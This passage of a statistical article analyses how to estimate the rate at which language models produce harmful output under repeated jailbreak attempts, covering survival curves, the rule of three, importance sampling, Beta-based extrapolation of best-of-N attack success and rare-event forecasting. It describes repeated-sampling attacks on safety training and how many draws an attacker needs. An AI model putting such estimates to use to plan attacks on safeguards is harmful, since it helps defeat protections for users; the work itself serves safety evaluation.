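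### A test with ten repeats

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator to repeated draws. Topol took 60 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, 20 from each of three categories. Each of three small models received the same prompt, word for word and in a new conversation each time, until a judge model labelled a response a jailbreak or ten attempts had passed. Responses that refused the overall request but supplied usable steps also counted as jailbreaks.

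The table adds a final column, read from the survival figures, to Topol's overall results.

| Model | Success rate | S(5) | S(10) | Published median | Median from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 | 6 to 10 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 | more than 10 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 | more than 10 |

In every row, the success rate and S(10) add up to 1 because every prompt had the same budget of ten. The curve also shows when the failures happened, but a running count of failed prompts would have produced the same curve.

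The published medians are wrong. A median survival time is the first draw by which at least half the prompts have produced harmful output. For Llama 3.2, 90% of prompts had produced none after ten draws, so its median can't be 2. That figure can only describe the six prompts that did produce harmful output. Phi-3 Mini's median can't be 2 either, because 57% of its prompts survived five draws. The error is worse within categories. On misinformation prompts, Topol contrasts a median of 1 for Phi-3 Mini with 7 for Llama 3.2, but only one of Llama's 20 prompts in that category produced harmful output, so the 7 is just the draw on which that prompt did so.

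Topol also calls the censoring "informative" because resisting all ten attempts is evidence that a model is robust. That is true, but in the survival-analysis sense the censoring is uninformative, because Topol fixed the limit of ten in advance. The paper's own limitations section assumes uninformative censoring.

For Phi-3 Mini, the figures imply that 26 of 60 prompts failed in the first five attempts and only 5 of the remaining 34 in the next five. Every attempt began in a fresh conversation, so a given prompt was as risky on its sixth attempt as on its first. The hazard fell because the prompts most likely to fail had already failed and left the test, which means that p varied between prompts. Topol instead treats the early attempts as a "vulnerability window" and suggests that resetting the context might help, but the test already did this before each attempt.

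The paper doesn't give total draws, but we can narrow them down for Llama 3.2. The 54 surviving prompts took 540 draws and the six failures took between 6 and 60 more, so the pooled rate is between 1.0% and 1.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2.3%. For Qwen 3, the rate is about 0.7%, with an interval of 0.2% to 1.8%. These intervals assume equal risk, which is doubtful here too, but they overlap so much that the data can't clearly separate the two models. Topol's log-rank test, which compares the failures at each draw with the number expected if the models were equally risky, leads to the same conclusion (p = 0.48).

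### Recovering a rate from a success share

Many reports give only the share of prompts that yielded harm within the budget. If all prompts have the same p and a budget of n draws, the expected share is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and we can run the formula backwards:

p = 1 − (1 − share)^(1/n).

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without changing the wording. A Qwen3-based evaluator counted at least one success for half the requests, but none when each request got a single response. Success on 50% of requests within 100 draws corresponds to a rate of about 0.7% per draw.

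Simple keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a share of 100%. The formula then returns p = 1, which would mean that every response succeeded. A share of 100% provides only a lower limit on the rate. If the log also records the draw on which each request first succeeded, the pooled rate still works, so the timing matters most when nearly every request eventually succeeds.

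### When no draw is harmful

Careful campaigns against well-trained models often find no harmful output. The pooled rate is then 0/N, or zero, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate but a poor basis for a safety claim. The highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is more useful.

Setting the probability of n clean draws, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 gives the exact 95% upper bound,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

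Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the bound is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. The approximation is good even for n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk per operation ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. Eypasch concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on one small series.

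If a red team draws 3,000 samples and none is harmful, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful output is 0.1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million samples with no harmful output. Teams should also state whether their bound is one-sided or two-sided. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided convention even when there are no harmful outputs. At the 95% level, this replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n for n samples, or 0.12% for 3,000.

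The 95% describes the test. If the true rate were above 0.1%, a campaign of 3,000 draws would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a harmful output. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

Even a large budget can leave a bound that is too weak for a widely used product. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries. Olmo-3-7B responded harmfully to 0.3% of the queries when it gave one response to each and always chose the most likely token, but 17.9% produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 random draws. The other 257 queries produced none, so the rule of three gives each an upper bound of 0.03%. A service that received one of these queries a million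 times a day could therefore produce 300 harmful responses daily and remain consistent with the test.

### Using what the team already knows

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 article in *The American Statistician*, argues that upper bounds of this kind leave out useful knowledge. In one example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, none of 167 patients had a severe reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, but doctors already knew that the older agent caused such reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The article recommends a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a distribution of plausible rates based on that experience and updates it with the new data.

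Suppose an earlier version of a model gave 2 harmful outputs in 10,000 draws, and the new version gives none in 3,000. If the team counts the old results in full, its estimate falls from 0.02% to about 0.015%. This is sensible if the two versions are alike. But if the new training introduced a fault, the old data will make it harder to detect, and finding such faults is a large part of why teams test new versions. It seems better to report the bound from the new draws alone, with the Bayesian estimate beside it.

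The article also warns that cautious bounds can mislead when used in later calculations. Suppose model A gave no harmful outputs in 3,000 draws, and model B gave 10 in 100,000. The 95% upper bound is 0.1% for A and 0.017% for B. A buyer who picks the model with the lower bound will choose B, mainly because it was tested more, even though the data don't show which model is safer.

### Rates too low for plain sampling

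*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Engineers testing very reliable parts have the same problem, so they often raise the heat or voltage to make the parts fail sooner. They then need a physical model to convert the failure rate under stress into the rate under normal use.

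Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to do something similar for language models. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, count safe responses as zero, and average over all the draws. The weights correct exactly for the alteration, so the average is an unbiased estimate of the original rate. In their tests, this method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

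The method requires access to the model's internals and its token probabilities, which an outside tester usually lacks. The rule of three also no longer applies, because the weighted draws come from an altered model rather than directly from the original. If the altered model never produces some type of harm, the estimate can be far too low with no warning in the data. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and periodically move the budget towards partial responses that look more likely to end in harm.

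Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses and add up the exact probability of each one they find. If the judge's labels are right, the sum is a guaranteed lower limit on the true rate. Evaluators can use it to prove that a model is riskier than some standard allows, but not that the model is safe enough.

### Demonstration tests in engineering

A manufacturer can prove that a product meets a reliability target by running a demonstration test, which the product passes if it fails no more than an agreed number of times in an agreed period. According to NIST's tables, to show at 95% confidence that the mean time between failures is at least M, the test must last 3.00 × M if no failures are allowed (the rule of three again), 4.74 × M if one is allowed, and 16.96 × M if ten are.

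US defence programmes also have a "three times rule", which is easy to confuse with the rule of three. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence centre for test methods, gives the example of a drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures. The test lasts 300 hours and allows one failure. A test of that length would provide 95% confidence if it allowed no failures, but allowing one reduces this to 80%.

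The shortest test is not always the best, because short tests often reject marginally acceptable equipment, as NIST points out. Suppose a model must be shown, with 95% confidence, to produce at most one harmful output per 1,000 draws, and its true rate is one per 2,000.

| Harmful outputs allowed | Draws required | Chance that this model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 32% |
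| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% |

Even a model ten times safer than the standard would fail the zero-harm test about a quarter of the time. A developer whose model fails may be tempted to run the test again and report only the clean result, which invalidates the stated confidence level. A longer test that allows a few harmful outputs reduces that temptation. If the harms are severe, though, nobody may be willing to release a model after seeing even one.

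All of these tests end at a fixed time, so the number of failures is random. Engineers can instead fix the number of failures and let the time vary. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a test that runs until the r-th failure and rejects the product if the total time on test is below a threshold. The designer picks r to limit both the risk of rejecting a good product and the risk of accepting a bad one. The standards body ASTM (2021) covers both ways of ending a test in its sampling plans for life tests.

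The precision of a failure-terminated test is known in advance, since the relative error depends mostly on r, the number of failures. But the test has no fixed end, which NIST says managers rarely accept. A red team that insisted on seeing 10 harmful outputs would need about 10 million draws on average from a model with a rate of one in a million, and would never finish with a model that could not produce the harm.

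A demonstration test also covers only the conditions under which it ran. Failure rates estimated from life tests with no failures usually assume a constant rate, and they apply to the test conditions until someone converts them to conditions of use (NASA, 2023). Similarly, 3,000 draws with no harmful output at temperature 0.7 do not bound the rate at temperature 1.0. The prompt that Nazeri and colleagues tested illustrates this.

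Engineers routinely shorten a test by running several machines at once, treating ten machines run for 100 hours each as equal to one machine run for 1,000 hours. A red team does the equivalent when it treats 3,000 draws from one prompt as the same evidence as one draw from each of 3,000 prompts. This is valid only if all the prompts carry the same risk.

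## Prompts with unequal risk, and risk beyond the tested budget

Prompts in a real campaign rarely carry the same risk. Suppose 90% of them yield harm with probability 0.0001 on each draw and the other 10% with probability 0.1. The average risk per draw is 1.01%. Each prompt's risk stays constant from draw to draw, but the hazard across the whole set falls because the risky prompts yield harm early and leave the test.

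| Draw | Risky prompts among those still under test | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.01% |
| 11 | 3.7% | 0.38% |
| 21 | 1.3% | 0.14% |
| 101 | almost none | 0.01% |

An analyst who treated 1.01% as a constant hazard would predict harm from nearly all prompts within 1,000 draws. The true share is 18.6%, made up of all the risky prompts and about a tenth of the others.

The hazard at any draw is the average p among the prompts still under test. Call this average m, and let v be the variance of p among the same prompts. A prompt stays in the test with probability 1 − p, so the average at the next draw is

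E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = m − v/(1 − m).

The pooled hazard therefore falls at every draw unless all the remaining prompts have the same risk, in which case v is zero. In the example, v starts at about 0.0009, so the hazard drops from 1.01% to 0.92% at the second draw. The hazard fell in Topol's test of Phi-3 Mini for the same reason.

### Early stopping underweights risky prompts

In a large campaign, stopping each prompt at its first harmful output leaves the pooled rate unbiased only if every prompt has the same p. With a budget of 20 draws per prompt, a risky prompt in the example takes 8.8 draws on average before it yields harm or reaches the cap, while a low-risk prompt takes almost all 20. The risky prompts are therefore 10% of the set but contribute less than 5% of the draws, and the pooled rate is 0.48%, under half the true mean of 1.01%.

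Testing more prompts doesn't reduce the bias, and a larger budget makes it worse. With a cap of 1,000 draws, the pooled rate in this example is only 0.02%, because nearly all the draws then come from low-risk prompts.

The simplest remedy is to take the same number of draws from every prompt, including those that have already produced harmful output. If the campaign is over and sampling stopped at each prompt's first harmful output, the team can use only the first draw from each prompt. The share of these draws that are harmful is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the mean rate. With 1,000 prompts, its standard error in the example is 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for 20 draws from each prompt.

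The 0.12 figure comes from treating the 1,000 prompts as the independent units. Treating all 20,000 draws as independent would give 0.07, which is too small because draws from the same prompt resemble one another. Early stopping does not affect the attack success rate at 20, which depends only on whether each prompt had a successful attack within 20 draws.

### Proschan's air conditioners

Engineers found the same puzzle in machine failure records. Pooled records often show a falling failure rate, even though parts wear out and should fail at a rising rate. In 1963 the statistician Frank Proschan offered an explanation based on the air-conditioning systems of 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. Crews repaired these systems after each failure.

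*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how Proschan tested each plane's failure times for a trend, combined the results, and found no significant trend within planes. He then pooled the intervals between failures from all the planes. The pooled data pointed towards a falling failure rate, and a result that extreme would have been unlikely if every plane had shared one constant rate (p = 0.007). Proschan concluded that each plane had its own constant rate, since mixing different constant rates always produces a falling one.

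A later analysis in the same paper confirms that the planes differed, with failure rates that typically varied by about a third around the average. But it also finds that a plane's failure rate rises slightly with age, by about 12% each time its age doubles (p = 0.022). So in the pooled data, the risk of failure fell with time since the last repair, even though the planes were slowly getting worse with age.

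Individual planes may also have changed in opposite directions. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026), which uses records of 13 aircraft from Proschan's data, shows failures getting closer together over time on one plane and further apart on another. A test that combines all the planes can miss such changes because they partly cancel.

### Telling mixing from a real change

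With fresh draws from an unchanged system, mixing is the only explanation for a falling hazard. In a conversation, the hazard may fall because the model becomes more cautious over successive turns or because the riskiest conversations have already failed.

Running one conversation per prompt generally isn't enough to identify differences in risk between prompts. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* explains that differences between units are generally identifiable only if analysts observe several events on each unit or several units share the same hidden risk. A red team can meet this condition by running the whole conversation from the start many times for each prompt.

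Suppose prompt A has a hazard of 20% at every turn, prompt B has a hazard of 1%, and each is run in 100 conversations. The pooled hazard falls from 10.5% at turn 1 to 3.4% at turn 10. For A alone, about 20 of 100 conversations would fail at turn 1, and about 8 of the 41 still going would fail at turn 5. Both rates are about 20%, so the pooled hazard falls only because the two prompts are mixed. If A's hazard had dropped to 5% by turn 5, mixing between prompts could not explain that drop.

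Some selection remains even within one prompt. The model's early responses vary at random, and the conversations still free of harm at turn 5 may be those that happened to open with a firm refusal. The tester can remove this effect by saving a transcript up to the end of turn 4 and sampling turn 5 from it many times, which gives the hazard after that exact history. Repeating this at several points in one saved transcript shows how the risk changes along that conversation, although other conversations may develop differently.

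### Clean results when risk is concentrated

If 3,000 draws produce no harmful output, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of harm. Suppose the true mean rate is 0.1%, but all the risk comes from 1% of the prompts, which produce harmful output on 10% of their draws. The chance of seeing no harmful output then depends on how the team divides the 3,000 draws among prompts.

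| Prompts tested | Draws per prompt | Chance of seeing no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 300 | 10 | 14% |
| 30 | 100 | 74% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 99% |

For 300 prompts with 10 draws each, the probability of seeing no harmful output is (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9^10)^300. With few prompts, a clean result usually occurs because the sample contained no risky prompts, in which case more draws from the same prompts would not reveal any.

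The 0.1% bound holds for one draw from each of 3,000 prompts if the team picked the prompts at random from the population it cares about. With 300 prompts and ten draws each, a bound that holds however unevenly the risk is spread must be based on the number of prompts. At 95% confidence, at most about 1% of prompts (3 in 300) would yield harm within ten draws. The mean rate per draw can't be higher than that share, so its upper bound is also 1%, ten times the figure from counting draws. The extra draws per prompt still help find prompts whose risk is too small to appear in a single draw.

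Different wordings of one request can also carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful queries 25 times, without trying to make the wording more effective, and estimated the risk of every version. The estimates for a single query often differed by several orders of magnitude. For one query put to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. Because 19% is the highest of 25 estimates, it illustrates how wide the spread can be rather than the risk of a typical rewording. A benchmark with one wording per request samples very little of that spread.

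### Extrapolating with a Beta distribution

Teams often want the attack success rate at a budget of N draws per prompt, where N is larger than the number n they tested. A simple way to estimate it is to treat each prompt's share of harmful draws, k/n, as its true per-draw risk p, and average 1 − (1 − k/n)^N over the prompts. This tends to underestimate the rate, because a prompt with no harmful output in 100 draws gets an estimated risk of zero at any budget.

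Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead model how risk varies across prompts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

The parameter α governs how many prompts have a risk close to zero. The smaller it is, the more of them there are.

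The Beta distribution makes the falling hazard easy to calculate. A prompt survives a draw with probability 1 − p, so each safe draw multiplies the density by 1 − p, which simply raises β by 1. The prompts still under test at draw n therefore follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + n − 1. The hazard is the mean of that distribution:

h(n) = α / (α + β + n − 1).

Multiplying together one minus the hazard at each draw gives the share of prompts with no harm after N draws:

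S(N) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

For large n, each factor is close to 1 − α/n. The logarithm of the product therefore falls by roughly α × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), and that sum grows like ln N. The result is a power law:

S(N) ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

Survival falls far more slowly under this law than it would if all prompts had the same p. Suppose 40% of prompts have produced no harmful output after 100 draws. With α = 0.4, the law predicts that 16% will still have produced none after 1,000 draws. With the same p for all prompts, the figure would be 0.4^10, or about 0.01%.

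Feng and colleagues estimate α by finding the values of α and β that make the observed counts of harmful draws most probable. This accounts for the fact that a count of 0 in 100 is compatible with many values of p. An older approach fits the Beta curve to the observed shares as if they were exact, which fails when a share is zero because the calculation needs the logarithm of each share. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises a workaround that sorted the shares into bins as not being a principled estimator. Analysts can also fit the Beta model to a log that stops at the first harm, since h(n) and S(n) give the probability of every possible stopping time.

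SABER's main estimator starts from the success rate measured at n draws and uses only α to extend it:

1 − ASR(N) = (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where ASR(N) is the attack success rate at N. Feng and colleagues tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench with three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. They took 10,000 samples per request to establish the true rates, then predicted the success rate at 1,000 draws from only 100. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the simple approach. In one combination the true rate was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4% and the simple approach 77.2%.

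The prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, once by 6 points. A safety team would usually prefer predictions that are too high. Three of the true rates were also above 99%, which leaves little room for error and helps lower the average error.

SABER assumes that each request has a fixed risk and that its draws are independent. An attacker that learns from earlier failures would violate this. SABER also assumes that the Beta curve has the right shape, and the fit passed statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. The fitted α applies only to one combination of requests, attack method, model and judge, so a team has to re-estimate it when any of them changes. The test covers only a tenfold extrapolation, so it provides little evidence about predictions at a million draws.

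The same model can estimate how many draws an attacker would need to reach a given success rate, but the estimate is very sensitive to α. If attacks succeed on 80% of requests within 100 draws, reaching 95% takes about 570 draws when α is 0.8 and 3,200 when it is 0.4. The success rate grows more slowly when α is smaller. Feng and colleagues state the opposite when discussing this calculation, but their formula gives the result above.

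### How far the power law can be trusted

Other work disagrees about how well power laws describe repeated sampling. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the gap between the success rate and 100% shrinks exponentially with more samples for each prompt, but the average gap across prompts follows a power law. The power law comes from the prompts with risks close to zero. Llama 3 8B had too few of these prompts, so its average did not follow a power law.

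*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows a clean power law. Earlier work reported that the curve switches to exponential growth at large budgets, which the paper finds consistent with the limited size of the data sets. Any finite set contains one most resistant prompt. Once all the others have produced harmful output, the average depends on that prompt alone, and the probability that it has not yet done so falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A curve fitted to a small benchmark may therefore describe its few most resistant prompts rather than a general law.

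*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n draws per prompt determine only the first n moments of the risk distribution, meaning the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. The success rate at a larger budget also depends on higher moments. Adding prompts makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but neither more prompts nor better curve fitting can determine the higher ones. A team that extrapolates from 100 draws to 1,000 therefore relies on the Beta assumption to supply moments 101 to 1,000.

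Long-range forecasts can differ widely even with a large data set. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, studied 504,624 hard drives and 31,881 failures at a storage company. Statistical models with similar three-year forecasts gave fifteen-year survival probabilities up to 18 percentage points apart. Only 2% of the recorded operating time came from drives more than eight years old, which left little evidence for choosing between the statistical models. Amer and Long also found that accounting for differences between drive models, together with their attributes, improved forecasts about four times as much as using a more elaborate lifetime curve. For a red team, this suggests modelling the differences between prompts before refining the shape of the hazard.

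### Prompts that may never yield harm

Under the plain Beta model, every prompt eventually yields harm if the attacker keeps drawing. That may be wrong for some prompts. Cancer researchers have a similar problem with patients whose disease never returns, and they use **cure models**, which let part of the population have no risk at all. If π is the share of prompts that never yield harm, and S₁(N) is the survival function for the rest, then

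S(N) = π + (1 − π) × S₁(N).

The attack success rate then levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. Feng and colleagues include a version for "unbreakable" requests in their appendix, using the Beta model for S₁.

A prompt could have exactly zero risk if, for example, a filter caught every harmful response to it. Without a filter, ordinary sampling at a positive temperature gives every token some probability, so a harmful response is usually possible, even if very unlikely. Some software excludes the least likely tokens, which can reduce a tiny risk to zero.

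Finite data can't distinguish zero risk from very small risk. Suppose a team takes 100 draws from each of 1,000 prompts, and 300 prompts yield no harm. Those 300 might have p = 0, or they might have p = 0.000001, in which case there was a 97% chance that all 30,000 of their draws would be clean. Both explanations fit the data almost equally well, but after a million draws per prompt, we would expect harm from none of the 300 under the first and from about 190 under the second.

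At 1,000 draws per prompt, the two explanations' predictions differ by less than one prompt on average, so a team forecasting for an attacker with a small budget doesn't need to choose between them. For a large budget, the team should report predictions both with and without a group of zero-risk prompts, because the fitted value of π mostly reflects the curve assumed for the other prompts.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt in a larger set

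Deployment also brings new prompts, some of them riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, estimates the highest p likely to appear among a much larger number of prompts, rather than what happens after more draws from the same prompts.

The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values tends towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies after they convert each prompt's p to a score,

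ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score is approximately a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. If Q(n) is the risk level exceeded by only one prompt in n, the line implies that −ln Q(n) changes by the same factor each time n increases tenfold.

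For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10^−4. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its previous size. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives exponents of 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is a risk of about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

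The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is often useful, but a user can't tell from a single forecast whether it is badly wrong.

These tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it can be computed directly from a model's token probabilities. A real response can convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that any useful answer would contain. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the risks were larger and so easier to measure.

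They also forecast what they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful response when each of n prompts gets a single draw:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. Ten thousand prompts with a risk of 0.0001 each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful output. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half that of the log-normal method.

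All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which would no longer hold if attackers adapted to the model. The fit also depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude.

### Measuring small risks directly

A team with enough computing power can sample far more instead of extrapolating. Angell and colleagues did this with five models. Under greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token), Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the 313 queries. After 10,000 random samples per query, 74.0% of the queries had produced at least one harmful response. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest rates of the five.

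The greedy result comes from a different temperature, so it is not the hazard at the first random draw. Even so, a team that relied on it would have missed the large differences that appeared later. The queries also differed greatly in risk. If every query put to Llama-3.1-8B had a 1.6% risk per draw, practically all would have produced harm within a few hundred draws, but 26% had produced none after 10,000.

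This brute-force test took more than 3 million responses per model. Importance sampling reduces that cost. To write its estimate as a formula, let P(x) be the probability of response x under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the altered one, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 otherwise. With k responses x₁ to x_k from the altered model, the estimate is

estimated p = (1/k) × [h(x₁)P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + h(x_k)P(x_k)/Q(x_k)].

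The altered model produces x with probability Q(x), which cancels the Q(x) in the denominator. The expected value is therefore the sum of P(x) over all harmful responses, which is p.

Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and each is 0.0005 times as likely under the original model. This ratio is the response's weight. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001. Plain sampling would need about a million draws, rather than 500, to see 100 harmful responses at that rate. Angell and colleagues found a smaller reduction in samples, of 10 to 20 times. Unequal weights are a common reason for a smaller reduction. If one response had a weight of 0.05 and the other 99 had weights near zero, the estimate would still be about 0.0001, but it would depend almost entirely on one response. A report should therefore give the largest weights as well as the number of harmful samples.

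Once a team has estimated p for each prompt, it can calculate the attack success rate at any N by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^N over the prompts, without fitting a Beta curve. The simple approach that SABER improved on uses the same formula, but here a prompt with a small risk doesn't get an estimate of zero just because 100 draws were clean.

The smallest estimates should be treated with caution. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 plain samples per query and left out queries where those samples contained no harm, so the comparison supports estimates only down to about one in 10,000. Some of their published estimates are below one in a billion, which 10,000 samples per query cannot confirm.

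They also used the estimates to predict the highest risk among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. But they split 7,725 reworded queries at random, with 30% for estimation and 70% for testing, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests is probably harder.

Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction in rollouts in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a 2026 forum post. They measure how often harm occurs in a series of models between the original and a less safe version of it. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extend it to the original, where harm is too rare to observe without many rollouts.

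The factor of 30 refers to how well the method sorts prompts, not to how accurately it estimates their rates. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts on which the model Qwen 3 4B gave no harmful response in 100 draws, and divided them by whether the model gave at least one harmful response in 100,000 draws. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random prompt from the riskier group above a random prompt from the other group. Making all of a method's estimates ten times too low would not change its score. A team could use such a ranking to decide which prompts to sample more, but it would need other evidence before putting the estimated rates in a safety report.

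Their comparison with importance sampling is also limited. They sampled directly from the less safe version, whereas Angell and colleagues first tuned their altered model to reduce the error. The results cover one small model, and the straight line is an observed pattern without a theoretical basis. If the line bends near the original model, the estimated rate will be wrong, and only further sampling from the original would reveal this.

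## Several kinds of harm that compete to come first

Most red teams test for more than one kind of harm. Suppose a team holds 10,000 conversations with a model and looks for harm A, such as a leak of personal data, and harm B, such as a violent threat. It stops each conversation at the first harm of either type. At each turn, 2% of the conversations still running produce A, 3% produce B and 25% end in a refusal.

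| Turn | Open at the start | Harm A | Harm B | Refusals | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 140 | 210 | 1,750 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 4,900 | 98 | 147 | 1,225 | 3,430 |
| Total | | 438 | 657 | 5,475 | 3,430 |

The team wants the probability of harm A within three turns. Dividing the 438 cases by all 10,000 conversations gives 4.38%. The Kaplan–Meier method, with every other ending treated as censoring, gives 5.88%. Leaving out the refused conversations gives 9.68%. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the three figures estimate different quantities.

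### From hazards to cumulative incidence

Let T be the turn at which a conversation ends in harm A, harm B or a refusal. The cause-specific hazard of A at turn t is

h_A(t) = P(T = t and the event is A | T ≥ t).

The estimates from the table are 200/10,000, 140/7,000 and 98/4,900, which are all 2%. *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (2025) derives the maximum-likelihood estimate of this hazard for continuous time, assuming the hazard is constant between events.

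For A to be the first event at turn t, the conversation must get through the earlier turns with no event of any type and then produce A. The probability of this is S(t − 1) × h_A(t), where S is the survival function for all the events together:

S(t) = S(t − 1) × [1 − h_A(t) − h_B(t) − h_R(t)], with S(0) = 1.

Here h_B and h_R are the hazards of harm B and of refusal. Adding up the turns gives the cumulative incidence of A:

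F_A(n) = S(0) × h_A(1) + S(1) × h_A(2) + … + S(n − 1) × h_A(n).

This sum, computed from the estimated hazards, is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. For the table, it equals 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.49 × 0.02, or 4.38%.

When every conversation has the same budget, the estimator gives the simple share, 438 out of 10,000. It becomes useful when budgets differ. Suppose the budget runs out after turn 2 for half of the 4,900 conversations still open. The other 2,450 produce 49 cases of A at turn 3, so the total number of A cases falls to 389 and the simple share to 3.89%. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is still 4.38%, because it multiplies the hazard at turn 3, 49/2,450, by the 49% of conversations that were still open after turn 2, including those whose budget ran out then.

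If the 10,000 conversations are independent, the 95% interval around 4.38% is about 4.0% to 4.8%. Repeated conversations from one prompt are not independent, nor are runs in which agents share a task. Bouke therefore recommends bootstrap intervals, which come from randomly resampling whole runs, or whole groups of related runs, many times and recalculating the estimate each time.

When the hazards are constant, as they are here, the sum has a closed form that Bouke uses for agents:

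F_A(n) = (h_A/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^n],

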